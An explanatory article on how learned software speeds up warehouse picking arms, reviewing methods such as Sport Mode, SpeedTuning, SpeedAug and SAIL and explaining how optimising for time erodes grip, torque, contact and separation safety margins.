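# Warehouse picking robots that tune their own speed: how safety margins shrink and what keeps them

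## How a picking arm moves and what its safety margins are

A picking robot is an industrial arm with a gripper at its end that moves single goods or packages from a pile, bin or shelf to another place. Warehouses automated carrying well before grasping. In October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, most of which move shelves and packages around, and only a few thousand arms that grasp things, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of an interview with a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that Robin, Amazon's fleet of package-handling arms, handles up to 6 million packages a day. Other companies are moving into goods that are harder to handle. Popa (2026) reported in *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando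 returns in Europe* that the robotics company Sereact had put two-armed robots to work on returned clothes in Germany and Poland.

Operators in effect pay for such arms by the pick, so the time each pick takes matters a great deal. *GOMP-FIT*, a 2021 paper on fast transport by robot arms, explains that slow motions are usually safe but reduce throughput, while fast ones can shear the item out of the gripper. For decades an engineer made that trade-off by choosing a speed, but software now increasingly makes it from data.

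### One pick, from camera image to release

*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the picking cycle in test cells that resemble Robin's. A conveyor brings a heap of packages within reach and stops. Colour and depth cameras photograph the heap. Software divides the image into one segment per package, then estimates how flat each surface is and which way it faces. It then generates candidate picks, each consisting of a point on a package, an orientation for the tool, and a choice of which of the tool's eight suction cups to switch on. Together the cups cover a 25 cm square.

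A model trained on past picks estimates each candidate pick's probability of success. The system ranks the candidates by that probability, then checks the highest-ranked ones for collisions. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes this order. The arm comes down, its cups seal against the package, and it lifts the package, swings across and releases it onto a waiting mobile robot. Sensors check whether the package arrived. If it fell back onto the conveyor, the arm tries again, which takes a few seconds. If it fell anywhere else, a person has to come and deal with it.

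Suction is the most common method for this kind of work because the gripper needs only one reachable surface. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) shows why loose items are harder to pick this way than parcels. Plush toys and plastic bags deform, bottles are round, transparent containers cause camera errors, and a badly chosen pick can open a box or damage a book.

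A finger grip avoids some of that damage. Amazon's stowing robot, which puts goods onto fabric shelves instead of picking them, holds each item between two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, chose this design partly because suction can pull boxes apart and crease books lifted by their covers. But fingers need two opposite faces to grip and some room around the item, and items in a heap often lack one or both.

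### Who may be near the arm

OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes the usual arrangements in its Technical Manual. In a fenced cell, barriers and light curtains keep people out while the arm runs automatically. Opening a gate or crossing a beam triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt after which work can resume. At a shared station, people and the arm use the same space during automatic operation, so safety depends on limits on speed, force or distance. Warehouses often mix the two. In the stowing system that Hudson and colleagues describe, one person inspects goods and feeds three robot cells, and people work alongside the robots.

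The other group, technicians, enters the cell to teach, adjust and repair the arm, sometimes with the power on. When it is on, OSHA expects the arm to be in manual mode, where it moves slowly and only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position.

Regulators have long worried about this group. OSHA's manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened outside normal running, during programming, testing and maintenance. OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* reported the same pattern in 1987, so the evidence is old and doesn't directly cover arms that learn. It is still relevant to them because every item that lands on the floor of a cell gives a person a reason to go there. A speed setting that causes more drops therefore brings people closer to the arm more often, even if no one is nearby when the arm is moving fast.

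### Path, trajectory and the four motion quantities

Each joint of an arm has a position (an angle, for a rotating joint). Speed is how fast the position changes, acceleration is how fast the speed changes, and jerk is how fast the acceleration changes. When a bus brakes suddenly, a standing passenger feels jerk as the initial lurch and acceleration as the steady pull that follows.

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, define an arm's limits as a minimum and maximum position, velocity, acceleration and jerk for each joint. The manufacturer supplies the values, and the user may set tighter ones. They note that researchers often ignore the jerk limit, although unlimited jerk shortens the life of the joints and makes the arm vibrate.

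A path is the line the arm follows through space, without timing. A trajectory adds the timing, giving each joint's position and speed at every moment. Many planners find the path first and then the timing. In *Critically fast pick-and-place with suction cups*, Pham and Pham (2018) use a planner to find a collision-free path, then compute the fastest timing along it that respects the limits. The resulting motion is not always the fastest possible, because a different path might allow better timing, but the method is fast and dependable.

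Running the same path on a faster or slower clock is called retiming, and its arithmetic matters for everything that follows. If a joint follows θ(*t*) and the new motion follows θ(*kt*), then

- speed grows by a factor of *k*,
- acceleration grows by *k*²,
- jerk grows by *k*³.

At 1.4 times the original speed, the acceleration is nearly double and the jerk is about 2.7 times as large. The force needed to drag an item along is its mass times its acceleration, so that force nearly doubles too. Force can therefore increase much more than speed, even when the time saved is modest.

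### Four margins

A safety margin is the gap between the operating point (a speed, force or separation) and the value at which harm or failure begins. The safe envelope is the set of positions, speeds, accelerations and separations within which testing or analysis has shown the system to be safe. For a picking arm, four margins matter: joint and torque limits, grip on the item, contact force, and separation from people.

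Joints and motors have the most explicit numerical limits. The arm in the Robin test cells has a rated payload of 35 kg and a reach of 1.83 m. A motor must supply enough torque, or turning force, to both hold the load up and accelerate it, so a light load moved violently can require as much torque as a heavy one moved gently. Exceeding the limit may wear out a gearbox or halt the work. Hudson and colleagues mention that the gantry carrying their arm accelerates hard enough to trigger protective stops unless software plans the arm's motion to account for this.

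A suction cup's grip margin is the difference between the pull it can exert and the load on it. The pull is the pressure difference times the cup's area. Pham and Pham used a laboratory cup with a radius of 12.5 mm at about 30 kPa below the surrounding air, which gives roughly 15 newtons, or the weight of 1.5 kg. A half-kilogram item hanging still takes up about 5 newtons, leaving a margin of 10. If the arm accelerates the item upward at 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of a falling object, the load doubles to about 10 newtons and the margin shrinks to 5. This example leaves out sideways forces, tilting and leaks, which all lower the load at which the item comes off.

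Contact force is the force with which the robot presses on goods, shelves or people. The stowing system uses a small robot to turn items the right way by pressing a foam disc onto them with 80 newtons, about the weight of 8 kg. Most boxed goods can withstand that. Hudson and colleagues allow lower forces for fragile items, since the failure value depends on the item, not the robot. Speed also matters, because a faster-moving tool has more energy to lose when it touches something.

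The familiar limit for separation from people is OSHA's maximum speed of 250 mm per second for an arm in manual mode with a technician inside the cell. At that speed, the tool moves at most 25 cm in a second, which gives a person some chance to step away.

In automatic operation, shared stations rely mostly on two safety methods. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it can always halt before a person reaches it, so it must keep a greater distance when it moves faster. Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but caps its force and pressure at levels meant to prevent injury. Both fall under ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard's 2025 edition includes material from an earlier specification on shared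 workspaces.

The margins affect each other. Slowing down near a person usually also helps the arm keep its grip, but braking is a form of acceleration, so a sudden stop can throw the item off the cup.

### Who sets the speed

Traditionally, an engineer sets the arm's speed limits at commissioning, when the installer tests a new cell before handing it over. Pham and Pham describe the common method for suction. The engineer caps the speed and acceleration of all joints, runs a series of test motions, and keeps the caps that gave the shortest average time without a failure. Someone has to repeat this for every combination of object and cup. Because the most delicate test motion determines the caps, they are too strict for most motions, and they still don't guarantee that an untested motion won't fail.

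When engineers don't know what goods an arm will handle, they have to plan for the heaviest and most awkwardly balanced item it might have to lift. The arm then moves everything at the low acceleration suited to that item, according to Nishi (2021) in *Evolvable Motion-planning Method using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an article from Hitachi.

If the worst-case item weighs 1 kg, the 15 newtons that the cup described above can bear will lift it with an upward acceleration of about 5 m/s², though a cautious engineer would stay well below that. A 200-gram item accelerated upward at the same 5 m/s² loads the cup with only 3 newtons, a fifth of what it can bear. This surplus is a by-product of using one setting for every item, but it also happens to cover worn cups, dusty cardboard and wrong entries in the weight database.

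Software that adjusts acceleration to each item uses the surplus safety margin to shorten picks. This is reasonable if the estimate of the item is good, but it makes protection against drops depend on that estimate. An error about an item's weight that is usually harmless under a worst-case setting may be enough to drop the item when the acceleration is tuned to it.

The people around the arm are also less able to predict how fast it will move. In 1987 OSHA described a worker who stayed near the robot and was responsible for "adjusting speeds, correcting grips, and freeing jam-ups", and who therefore knew how fast it was going to move. OSHA's current manual warns that when one program calls another with different speeds or accelerations, the change can surprise workers inside the robot's space. That warning concerns ordinary programs, but a speed that varies from pick to pick raises the same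 problem more often. The manual also says that where safety depends on a speed limit, a separate safety function should check that the robot stays within it, and a learned setting's good record does not meet that requirement.

### How the software learns

Engineers can train such software in a simulator, on a real robot, or on data from robots already in service.

Nishi's system practises in a simulated cell, which costs little and breaks nothing, and then runs on the real arm without further adjustment. Nishi argues that learning about dangerous motions in advance makes it impossible for the real robot to make them. That seems too strong to me as a general claim about simulation, because it holds only as far as the simulated cup, item and arm behave like the real ones, and suction and soft packaging are hard to simulate.

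Training on a real robot removes that doubt, but the robot has to fail to learn where its limits are. *GOMP-ST* (2022), a laboratory study of suction transport, deliberately causes failures to find the boundary between motions that keep the item on the suction cup and motions that lose it. It fits a model to that boundary, and a planner uses the model as an acceleration limit.

Robots that keep adjusting in service use their ordinary work as training data. Amazon's pick-success models learn from logs of which picks held and which failed, though they adjust the choice of pick and not the speed of the arm. Wang and colleagues point out that the arm can try only one or a few picks per scene, so nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out. Similarly, a log of picks at one speed would contain little about what happens at a higher one, and the only way to find out is to go faster with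 real goods. If engineers let the model change while the cell is running, instead of retraining it and testing it before release, the system at work is no longer quite the one that passed its safety tests.

Two training methods are common to all of these settings. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the arm remotely, and a neural network learns to produce the commands the person gave in similar situations. The network also learns the demonstrator's pace. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network learns without demonstrations by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each, and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total reward. In Kiemel and Kröger's version, the network receives the position, speed and acceleration of every joint, and any sensor readings the task requires. It outputs one number per joint that determines the next acceleration.

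The reward is the training process's only description of the job. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 point for every second a pick takes and 50 points for every dropped item. Over 200 picks, a change that saves half a second per pick but drops one more item gains 100 points and loses 50, so training favours it. The penalty makes avoiding drops a soft constraint, meaning that a violation only lowers the reward. The engineer has to judge whether 50 points is the right penalty, because training does not check it.

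A hard constraint is one that no permitted action can break. Kiemel and Kröger enforce theirs by restricting what the network's output can select. Software first calculates which accelerations are safe for a joint at that moment, and the network then outputs a number between −1 and 1 that selects a point within the safe range. Even a random number gives a motion within the joint's limits. This guarantee covers only the joint quantities in the calculation, so an arm can respect every joint limit and still throw a parcel across the cell unless there is also a limit for the grip. *GOMP-FIT* (2021) adds one by constraining the acceleration of the carried object.

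## How robots learn to run faster than they were taught

A robot that learns by imitation starts out slow because its policy, the trained network that controls it, copies slow demonstrations. People give these demonstrations by steering the robot remotely, which is awkward. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an operator on ALOHA, a widely used two-armed rig for remote teaching, needs over 15 seconds to cut some tape and fix it to a box, and over 22 seconds to put a velcro shoe on a foot. A person does either job by hand in under 5 seconds.

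Engineers can recover the lost time by cutting out pauses and corrections, which doesn't reduce the safety margin, or by moving the arm faster, which does, because acceleration grows with the square of the speed. Most of the methods below do some of both, and published results seldom show how much of the speed-up comes from each.

Those speed-ups are also measured against a human demonstrator's pace. Some industrial arms follow a planner that already computes the fastest timing the joints allow, which leaves much less time to save. So a result like "2.4 times faster" on a robot taught by remote control is a poor predictor of how much the same method would speed up such an arm.

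### Sport Mode: one multiplier for everything

The simplest method involves no learning about speed. Figure, a humanoid robot company, introduced it in 2025 as Sport Mode. Its robots move packages from one conveyor to another and turn them so that a scanner can read the shipping label. Their policy, Helix, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. The commands come in action chunks, short sequences that the robot carries out before the network produces the next one.

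According to Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, Helix outputs 200 commands for each second of motion. Sport Mode shortens a chunk of these commands, for example to 80% of its original length, by interpolating between neighbouring commands. The robot plays the shorter chunk at the same 200 commands per second, so it completes the same motion in 80% of the time, and the policy doesn't need retraining.

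Figure measured effective throughput, which is how fast the robot handles packages compared with its training demonstrations, including time lost to resets. Sport Mode worked well up to a 50% speed-up, where the robot handled packages faster than its demonstrators. Beyond that, throughput fell substantially because the motions became too imprecise and the system needed frequent resets.

The meaning of 50% here isn't entirely clear. Figure calls shortening a motion to 0.8 of its original time a 20% speed-up, although the motion becomes 1.25 times as fast. If 50% is measured the same way, the motion would take half the time, which would double its speed and quadruple its acceleration. In the usual sense, a 50% speed-up would mean 1.5 times the speed and 2.25 times the acceleration.

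The choice of measure has a larger effect on safety. Effective throughput reflects only the time a failure takes up, so a crushed parcel and a harmless miss lower it equally if each requires a five-second reset. An engineer who raises the multiplier until throughput peaks will go past the point where additional failures begin and stop where they waste as much time as the faster motion saves.

Figure has also saved time without speeding up the motion. *Scaling Helix*, a follow-up about three months after the first deployment, reports that handling time fell from about 5.0 to 4.05 seconds per package. The company credits more demonstrations, a larger network, a short visual memory, a record of the robot's recent positions, and force sensing. Simpler versions of the policy often stalled because their input didn't show how long the robot had been in the same state. They also turned packages again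 after the label had already been in view. Eliminating these delays should leave the grip margin roughly unchanged, and force sensing may widen the contact margin, since the robot can now stop pressing when it touches the conveyor.

### SpeedTuning: a second network that sets the pace

Sport Mode speeds up the delicate parts of a task as much as the easy ones. SpeedTuning, which Yuan and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2025 and posted online in August 2026, adds a speed policy: a second network whose only job is to decide how fast the first one's motions run. One cycle works like this:

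1. The task policy, which learned from demonstrations and no longer changes, receives camera images and joint positions. It outputs a chunk of future joint positions.
2. The speed policy receives the most recent images and joint readings. It picks one multiplier, *v*, from a short fixed list.
3. Software interpolates the chunk down to about 1/*v* of its length. At ALOHA's 50 commands per second, a chunk of 100 commands lasts 2 seconds. With *v* = 2.5 it shrinks to 40 commands and lasts 0.8 seconds.
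4. The robot carries out ten commands at that pace, and then the speed policy picks again.

The speed policy learns by reinforcement learning, with this reward at each step:

*r* = α·*v*^β + *s*

Here *s* is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much speed counts relative to success, and the exponent β sets how steeply the speed reward rises with the multiplier. The training algorithm, Rainbow DQN, estimates how much reward will follow from using each listed multiplier now, and the speed policy picks the one with the highest estimate. The algorithm stores past experience and reuses it many times, which reduces the number of episodes that must be run on a real robot.

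A short calculation shows why β makes a difference. Suppose a task takes *n* commands at the taught speed, the robot runs at a constant multiplier *v*, and the episode ends when the task does. The robot then needs *n*/*v* steps and collects α·*v*^β on each, for a total speed reward of α·*n*·*v*^(β−1). With β = 1 the total is the same at every speed, because a faster robot earns more per step over fewer steps. With β = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. (This ignores discounting, the usual practice of valuing later rewards slightly less, which also favours finishing early.)

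Yuan and colleagues compared values of β on one simulated task, moving a tea bag into a cup. They got the best combination of speed and success with β = 2 and used it in their main experiments. Training was less stable with β = 0, and β = 1 led to slower policies. Their account of higher values is harder to follow, because the main text warns that a large β makes the policy favour speed over finishing the task, but the appendix reports that β = 3 also settled at a lower speed-up than β = 2.

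The weight α sets how large a drop in the success rate a given gain in speed can offset. In a task of 500 commands with β = 2, raising *v* from 2 to 4 increases the total speed reward from 1,000α to 2,000α. If α were 0.0001, an illustrative value, the gain would be 0.1. A success is worth 1, so training would favour the faster pace unless it lowered the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The robot also collects the speed reward on every step of an episode that later fails.

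The reward has no other terms, so it leaves out acceleration, jerk, joint torque, contact force, slack in the grip, damage to the item and distance from people. A pour that almost missed the container scores the same as a clean one, so the reward gives the speed policy no signal of a near miss. Failures also all score the same, whether the robot spills one almond or throws the can. The only hard limit SpeedTuning itself puts on speed is the largest multiplier on the list.

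In tests, SpeedTuning sped up all six tasks by a factor of more than 2.4. Yuan and colleagues ran three tasks in simulation (passing a cube between grippers, inserting a peg, and transferring a tea bag) for 2,000 episodes each. They ran the other three on a real robot (throwing away a tea bag, putting food on a plate, and pouring almonds) for 20 episodes each. For a given speed, SpeedTuning succeeded more often than the same task policy with one uniform speed multiplier, especially in tasks where something swings or flows. In the almond task, it moved quickly while opening the lid and picking up the can, then slowed down for the pour, and finished in 200 steps instead of 500.

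The simulated results are solid for what they cover. The real-robot results are much weaker evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence). Yuan and colleagues also stopped the real-robot training before it converged, because convergence would have taken too many episodes. They suggest this as a reason for the slightly lower success rate on the real robot.

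### SpeedAug: changing the motion together with its speed

SpeedTuning leaves the task policy unchanged, so the robot can only play the same motions faster or slower. Some motions need a different shape at higher speeds. If software skips intermediate positions, for example, the arm may cut corners or overshoot and then have to brake hard.

In *SpeedAug*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025) resample the demonstrations at random speed factors between 1 and 3 and train a policy on the result, so that it produces slow and fast versions of each motion. They then fine-tune the whole policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

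This reward has no speed term, so the incentive to go faster comes entirely from discounting. In the simulated experiments, each decision step multiplies the value of a later success by 0.99, so a success 100 steps away is worth 0.37 and one 50 steps away is worth 0.61. A fast failure earns nothing, which avoids one flaw of SpeedTuning's reward, but this reward still omits every physical quantity that SpeedTuning's does.

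The real-robot test used a small arm that picked up 2.5 cm wooden blocks and put them in a box. After two rounds of practice totaling 16 minutes, the arm's throughput rose from 11.4 to 20.8 blocks per minute, 1.8 times the original rate, and it needed no more interventions per block than before. The 16 minutes don't include computation, which took six hours for a single round.

During practice, a human operator supplied the blocks, marked each success, and ended an episode after dangerous behaviour such as a hard collision with the table or the box. After a collision, the policy lost the rewards it could have earned in the rest of the episode, but only if the operator noticed the collision and judged it dangerous. Nam and colleagues warn that the policy runs at randomly varying speeds early in fine-tuning, which may be a safety concern.

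In a simulated task where the robot fits a square nut onto a peg, SpeedAug went through about 16,000 failed episodes before it reached double speed at 97% success. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the sped-up demonstrations, needed about 22,000. That many failures would be unacceptable with real goods, though the block task shows that simpler work can need far less practice.

Nam and colleagues also tested SpeedTuning and found that it struggled to reach their success targets, which they attribute to the frozen task policy. The comparison deserves some caution because they used their own implementation of a competing method. Their explanation is plausible, though, because a speed policy that cannot change the robot's motions can only slow down the ones that fail at high speed.

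### SAIL: keeping the arm on its path

Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, speed up a policy without any trial and error on the robot. They concentrate on the control problem. When commands arrive faster, the arm lags further behind them. The cameras then record situations that never came up in training, and the next chunk may not fit the previous one. SAIL has four parts to deal with this:

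- **Consistent chunks.** The policy bases each new chunk on the end of the last one, so the motion stays smooth. If the arm has strayed too far from its commanded path, SAIL switches this off, since the old chunk has become a bad guide.
- **Tracking control.** The policy learns the positions that the arm reached in the demonstrations, not the positions that the operator commanded. A stiffer, more accurate controller then makes the arm follow them.
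- **Speed modulation.** The system switches between a slow and a fast setting that engineers choose in advance. It slows down when the gripper is about to open or close, or when the motion resembles the intricate parts of the demonstrations.
- **A latency limit.** The robot must not use up its commands before the next chunk is ready, so each command has to last at least the computing delay divided by the number of usable commands in a chunk.

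Latency sets a hard limit on the robot's speed. For example, if the delay is 200 milliseconds and the robot has 12 usable commands to cover it, each command must last at least about 17 milliseconds. If the demonstrations used 50 milliseconds per command, the robot can run at most three times as fast, whatever its motors could do. This limit keeps the commands flowing, but it doesn't account for the item or anyone nearby.

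On two real robot set-ups, Arachchige and colleagues ran each of seven tasks ten times with SAIL and ten times with a standard policy simply played faster. SAIL had the higher success rate on six of the seven tasks. It packed pieces of chicken in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for the sped-up policy, and stacked cups in 4 of 10, compared with 1 of 10. The largest speed-up on any task was about 3.2 times. The hardware comparison didn't include the policy at its taught speed, so it doesn't show how much the extra speed reduced reliability.

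The exception was wiping a board, where SAIL succeeded 7 times and the simpler method 9. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller could not adjust to sustained contact at high speed. Stiffness affects the contact margin in other tasks too, because a stiff arm pushes harder than a compliant one when something is in its way.

Most failures at high speed are ordinary, such as grasping two cups instead of one, missing a handle, knocking over other cups, or dropping fruit during a jerky motion. More worryingly, the robot's extra momentum in simulation sometimes threw a can out of the workspace. SAIL corrects for changes in how the arm follows its commands, but not for changes in how the object behaves. The main performance measure penalises all failures equally, so throwing a can out of the workspace counts the same as leaving it on the table.

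SAIL's rule for slowing down also suits finger grippers better than suction grippers. It slows the robot for the grasp and release and saves time on the swing between them. But with a suction gripper, acceleration pulls hardest on the item during the swing. Both of SAIL's detection methods would classify a long, simple arc as easy, even with a heavy parcel.

### Taking the pace from people

Several methods from 2026 look for a better way to set a robot's pace than a preset multiplier. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) uses video of people doing the task by hand. It divides the human and robot demonstrations into the same phases, such as approach, grasp, place and release, and compares how long each phase takes. If the robot's approach lasts three times as many video frames as the person's, the method speeds up that part of the robot's training data by a factor of three. It never slows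 a phase down.

They tested this on two bench tasks, with 20 trials each. One was straightening a rope, which people do quickly with a swing. The robot's average time fell from 14.8 to 5.6 seconds, and its success rate rose from 60% to 80%. The other was moving a small tower of blocks without toppling it. The time fell only slightly, from 14.5 to 12.9 seconds, but the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. Speeding everything up fourfold cut the success rate on the tower to 25%. Human timing therefore seems to indicate which tasks and phases tolerate speed.

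A person's pace is a limited guide to how much speed the robot tolerates. Oh and colleagues recorded people at about 20 frames per second and the robot at about 10, then compared the recordings by frame instead of by elapsed time. The target pace was therefore about half the human one, a factor set by the recording equipment. A person's pace also depends on what a human hand can hold on to, not on the pull of a suction cup.

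In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) also take the pace from people, but they don't need a fast demonstration of every motion. They train a model, the speed prior, on two large collections of demonstrations. In one, people steered a robot remotely. In the other, they moved a gripper by hand, which is quicker. For a given path, the model predicts the range of speeds that people moving the gripper by hand would use. The researchers then retime the slow demonstrations to the middle of that range and train the robot's policy on them. The policy also learns the upper part of the range, for when the operator wants more speed.

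They found that retiming remote-control data to the pace of the handheld gripper sped the arm up more around grasps and releases (1.57 times) than in between (1.28 times), although the usual rule is to slow down at the grasp. Much of the time saved there was hesitation, since people who steer a robot remotely hesitate most just before a grasp. The retimed demonstrations were also smoother than the originals.

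Moon and colleagues also treat the predicted pace as an upper bound. Their controller runs each chunk at that pace, slowing only the parts that would otherwise break a limit on joint velocity, acceleration or torque. It checks each plan before the robot uses it, and brakes if no acceptable plan exists. It therefore enforces the hard constraints that SpeedTuning and SpeedAug leave out of their rewards. Like Kiemel and Kröger's limits, though, these cover only the robot and not its grip on the item.

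In a laboratory test, the robot stacked three cups in 3.5 seconds instead of 6.0 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at both speeds. A policy trained only on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 30. In towel folding, a policy with the original timing succeeded in 4 of 30 trials with a standard controller and 29 of 30 with the new one. Some failures that seem to come from speed may therefore come from a controller that can't keep up. Moon and colleagues note that use near people would need further safety validation.

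### Speed as a command

Other methods make speed an input, so that one policy can run at several paces. *TempoVLA* (2026) trains a policy on demonstrations at varied speeds, with the speed given as a number. An external vision-language model can then choose that number as the scene changes. In *TempoBridge*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) take the desired tempo from words in the instruction and adjust a policy's commands to match, leaving the policy otherwise unchanged. In simulation, this raised the share of trials that met their tempo criterion from 52.6% to 89.7%. They also demonstrated the method on a physical robot.

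When the sentence that describes a robot's job also sets its speed, any person or program that can write the sentence can change the speed. A warehouse might find this convenient for telling a robot to go slowly with glassware.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more cautious arrangement in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*. Their policy generates a chunk of actions at each of three speeds, and a selector compares them before the robot moves. One version of the selector takes the fastest chunk that stays within set bounds on movement, rotation and changes in the hand. The other returns a speed based on the situation, along with a confidence score.

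They tested the second version on tidying a table. Without training at higher speeds, a policy that skipped two of every three commands succeeded in 10 of 20 trials. With that training, it succeeded in 18 of 20 at the fastest setting. With the selector as well, it succeeded in 19 of 20 at an average speed-up of 1.7 times. The improvement from training is large, but the result with the selector is only one trial better.

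When the selector's confidence is low, the robot keeps its previous speed. This default is questionable because a robot that was already moving fast will stay fast when confidence in that speed is lowest. Falling back to the slowest setting would slow the work somewhat but be easier to defend.

### What warehouse operators have published

Sport Mode is the only one of these methods that has been tested on warehouse work, when Figure used it to sort packages on a conveyor. SpeedTuning, SpeedAug, SAIL, EgoSpeedUp, the speed prior and GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 were tested on laboratory tasks with cups, blocks, food, towels and similar objects. None of those laboratory tests involved a suction gripper handling a stream of unfamiliar parcels.

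Little is public about learned arm speeds in working warehouses. Amazon's publications on its package-handling arms cover how the arms choose picks, not how fast they move. Amazon trained the ranking model in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* on more than 394,000 picks, and the arms handled over 200 million packages during the evaluation. In a later study by Li and colleagues, a second model shifts and rotates the chosen pick.

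The model in that work still accounts for motion. One of its inputs is the package's height, because height is related to momentum and can affect the sideways force on the cups. The software can therefore choose a better grip for a package that will pull hard during the swing. Amazon may well slow the swing for such packages too, but these publications don't describe it.

The University of Toronto's *Hold Tight, Move Fast* describes a project in which a graduate student, Kareem Elsawah, worked with Ocado Technology, part of the British online grocery company Ocado, on moving robot arms as fast as possible while dropping few items. The system combines machine learning with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion and carries out the first part of it. The university presents this as research with implications for online retail, so it doesn't show that Ocado's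 arms use the system in daily operation.

Amazon's figures give a rough sense of how reliable a faster arm would have to be. Over a million picks with each method, the test cells missed 2.23% of packages with the older method and 1.80% with the learned adjustments. A speed setting that raised the miss rate by half a percentage point, or 5,000 extra misses per million packages, would more than cancel that improvement. Tests with 10, 20 or 30 trials, like those behind most of the speed-ups above, cannot detect a change of that size.

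## Why optimising for time uses up the margin

A training objective that measures only time does nothing to preserve the gap between normal operation and failure. Four causes shrink that gap, and dealing with one does not remove the others. The fastest timing of a motion always runs at some limit, forces rise faster than speed, tests of a practical size miss rare failures, and the true limits shift after the robot has learned its speed.

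### The fastest motion runs at a limit

The classical results concern an arm that has to follow a fixed path, so only its speed along the path is open. Shin and McKay (1985), in *Minimum-Time Control of Robotic Manipulators with Geometric Path Constraints*, solved this problem, and Bobrow and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently. Leaving out friction, the torque that each joint's motor must supply at a given point on the path is

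torque = *m*·*a* + *c*·*v*² + *g*

Here *v* is the speed along the path, *a* is the acceleration along it, and *g* is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. The factors *m* and *c* depend on the arm's pose and load. Every motor has a maximum and a minimum torque, so each joint permits only a certain range of accelerations at that point, and the arm's acceleration has to stay within the range that all the joints share. This shared range usually narrows as *v* rises, and at some speed it disappears.

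If the arm crosses some stretch of the path without reaching any limit, its motion is not the fastest possible. It could accelerate slightly harder at the start, brake slightly harder at the end, and finish the stretch sooner at the same exit speed. In the fastest motion, therefore, at least one limit is active almost everywhere, because the arm is accelerating or braking as hard as some joint allows, or travelling at a speed limit. When the limits are on torque, Pham and Pham (2017) write in *Time-Optimal Path Tracking via Reachability Analysis*, the motors saturate "at almost every time instant". Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Augmented Dual Dynamic Programming for Optimal Path Parameterization*, extend this to limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk, and warn that such motions can cause vibration and tracking error.

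Newer planners use more of the remaining slack. If an engineer speeds up a whole motion by one factor, the point closest to its limit sets the maximum, and the rest of the motion keeps some margin. Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026), in *cuRoboV2-Fast*, describe a planner that also speeds up the rest, which cut the average duration of its planned motions by a further 15.7%. On a real arm that cleared a table and emptied a bin, it spent nearly twice the share of motion time at 90–100% of the velocity limit as the previous version did. Measured velocities could exceed their limits even though the plans respected them. Torque stayed below 90% of its limit for 99.6% of the time, so a motion can run close to its velocity limit and still have torque in reserve.

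When a planner runs the arm at a modelled limit, any overestimate of that limit becomes a violation. Take a straight move of 1 m from rest to rest, with a modelled acceleration limit of 5 m/s². The fastest motion accelerates at that limit for half the distance, brakes at it for the other half, and takes 0.89 seconds. If the true limit is 4.5 m/s², 10% lower, the arm exceeds it for the entire move. A planner restricted to 80% of the modelled limit would take 1.00 second and stay 11% below the true one. Going from 90% to 100% of the modelled limit shortens this move by only about 5%.

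In *Time-Optimal Path Tracking for Industrial Robots*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2019) used a model of a six-joint arm to plan its fastest motion while keeping every calculated torque within its limit. When the real arm ran the motion, the measured torques exceeded the limits at some points, on both a straight path and a curved one. The researchers note that overloading a motor like this shortens its life and can cause unexpected downtime.

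An arm at its torque limit also has no torque left to correct errors. *Real-time Acceleration-continuous Path-constrained Trajectory Planning* (2018) gives this as a reason why time-optimal motions follow their path poorly under disturbances such as friction. Pham and Pham simulated an arm that started 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from its intended joint positions. Under two standard controllers that followed the fastest timing, the error grew to 0.49 radians. Their own controller calculates in advance which speeds leave enough torque to correct errors of a set size, and keeps the arm within those speeds. With it, the error never exceeded its starting value, and the motion took 1.021 seconds instead of 1.017. This was one simulated swing, so the slowdown could be larger elsewhere, but it suggests that keeping a useful torque reserve can add very little time.

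A planner that optimises for time can exceed any limit missing from its model. In tests for *GOMP-FIT*, a planner with limits on the joints but not on the load spilled up to 90% of the contents of open containers. With a constraint on the load's acceleration as well, it spilled nothing, and its motions were 0% to 50% slower, depending on the obstacles and how much tilt the container tolerated.

Motor specifications may also omit a jerk limit. Without one, the fastest motion can switch abruptly from full acceleration to full braking. Lee, Bylard and colleagues tested motions from a real box-loading application and reported that the suction gripper was more likely to lose the box when the planner ignored jerk (*On the Performance of Jerk-Constrained Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Industrial Manipulators*, 2024).

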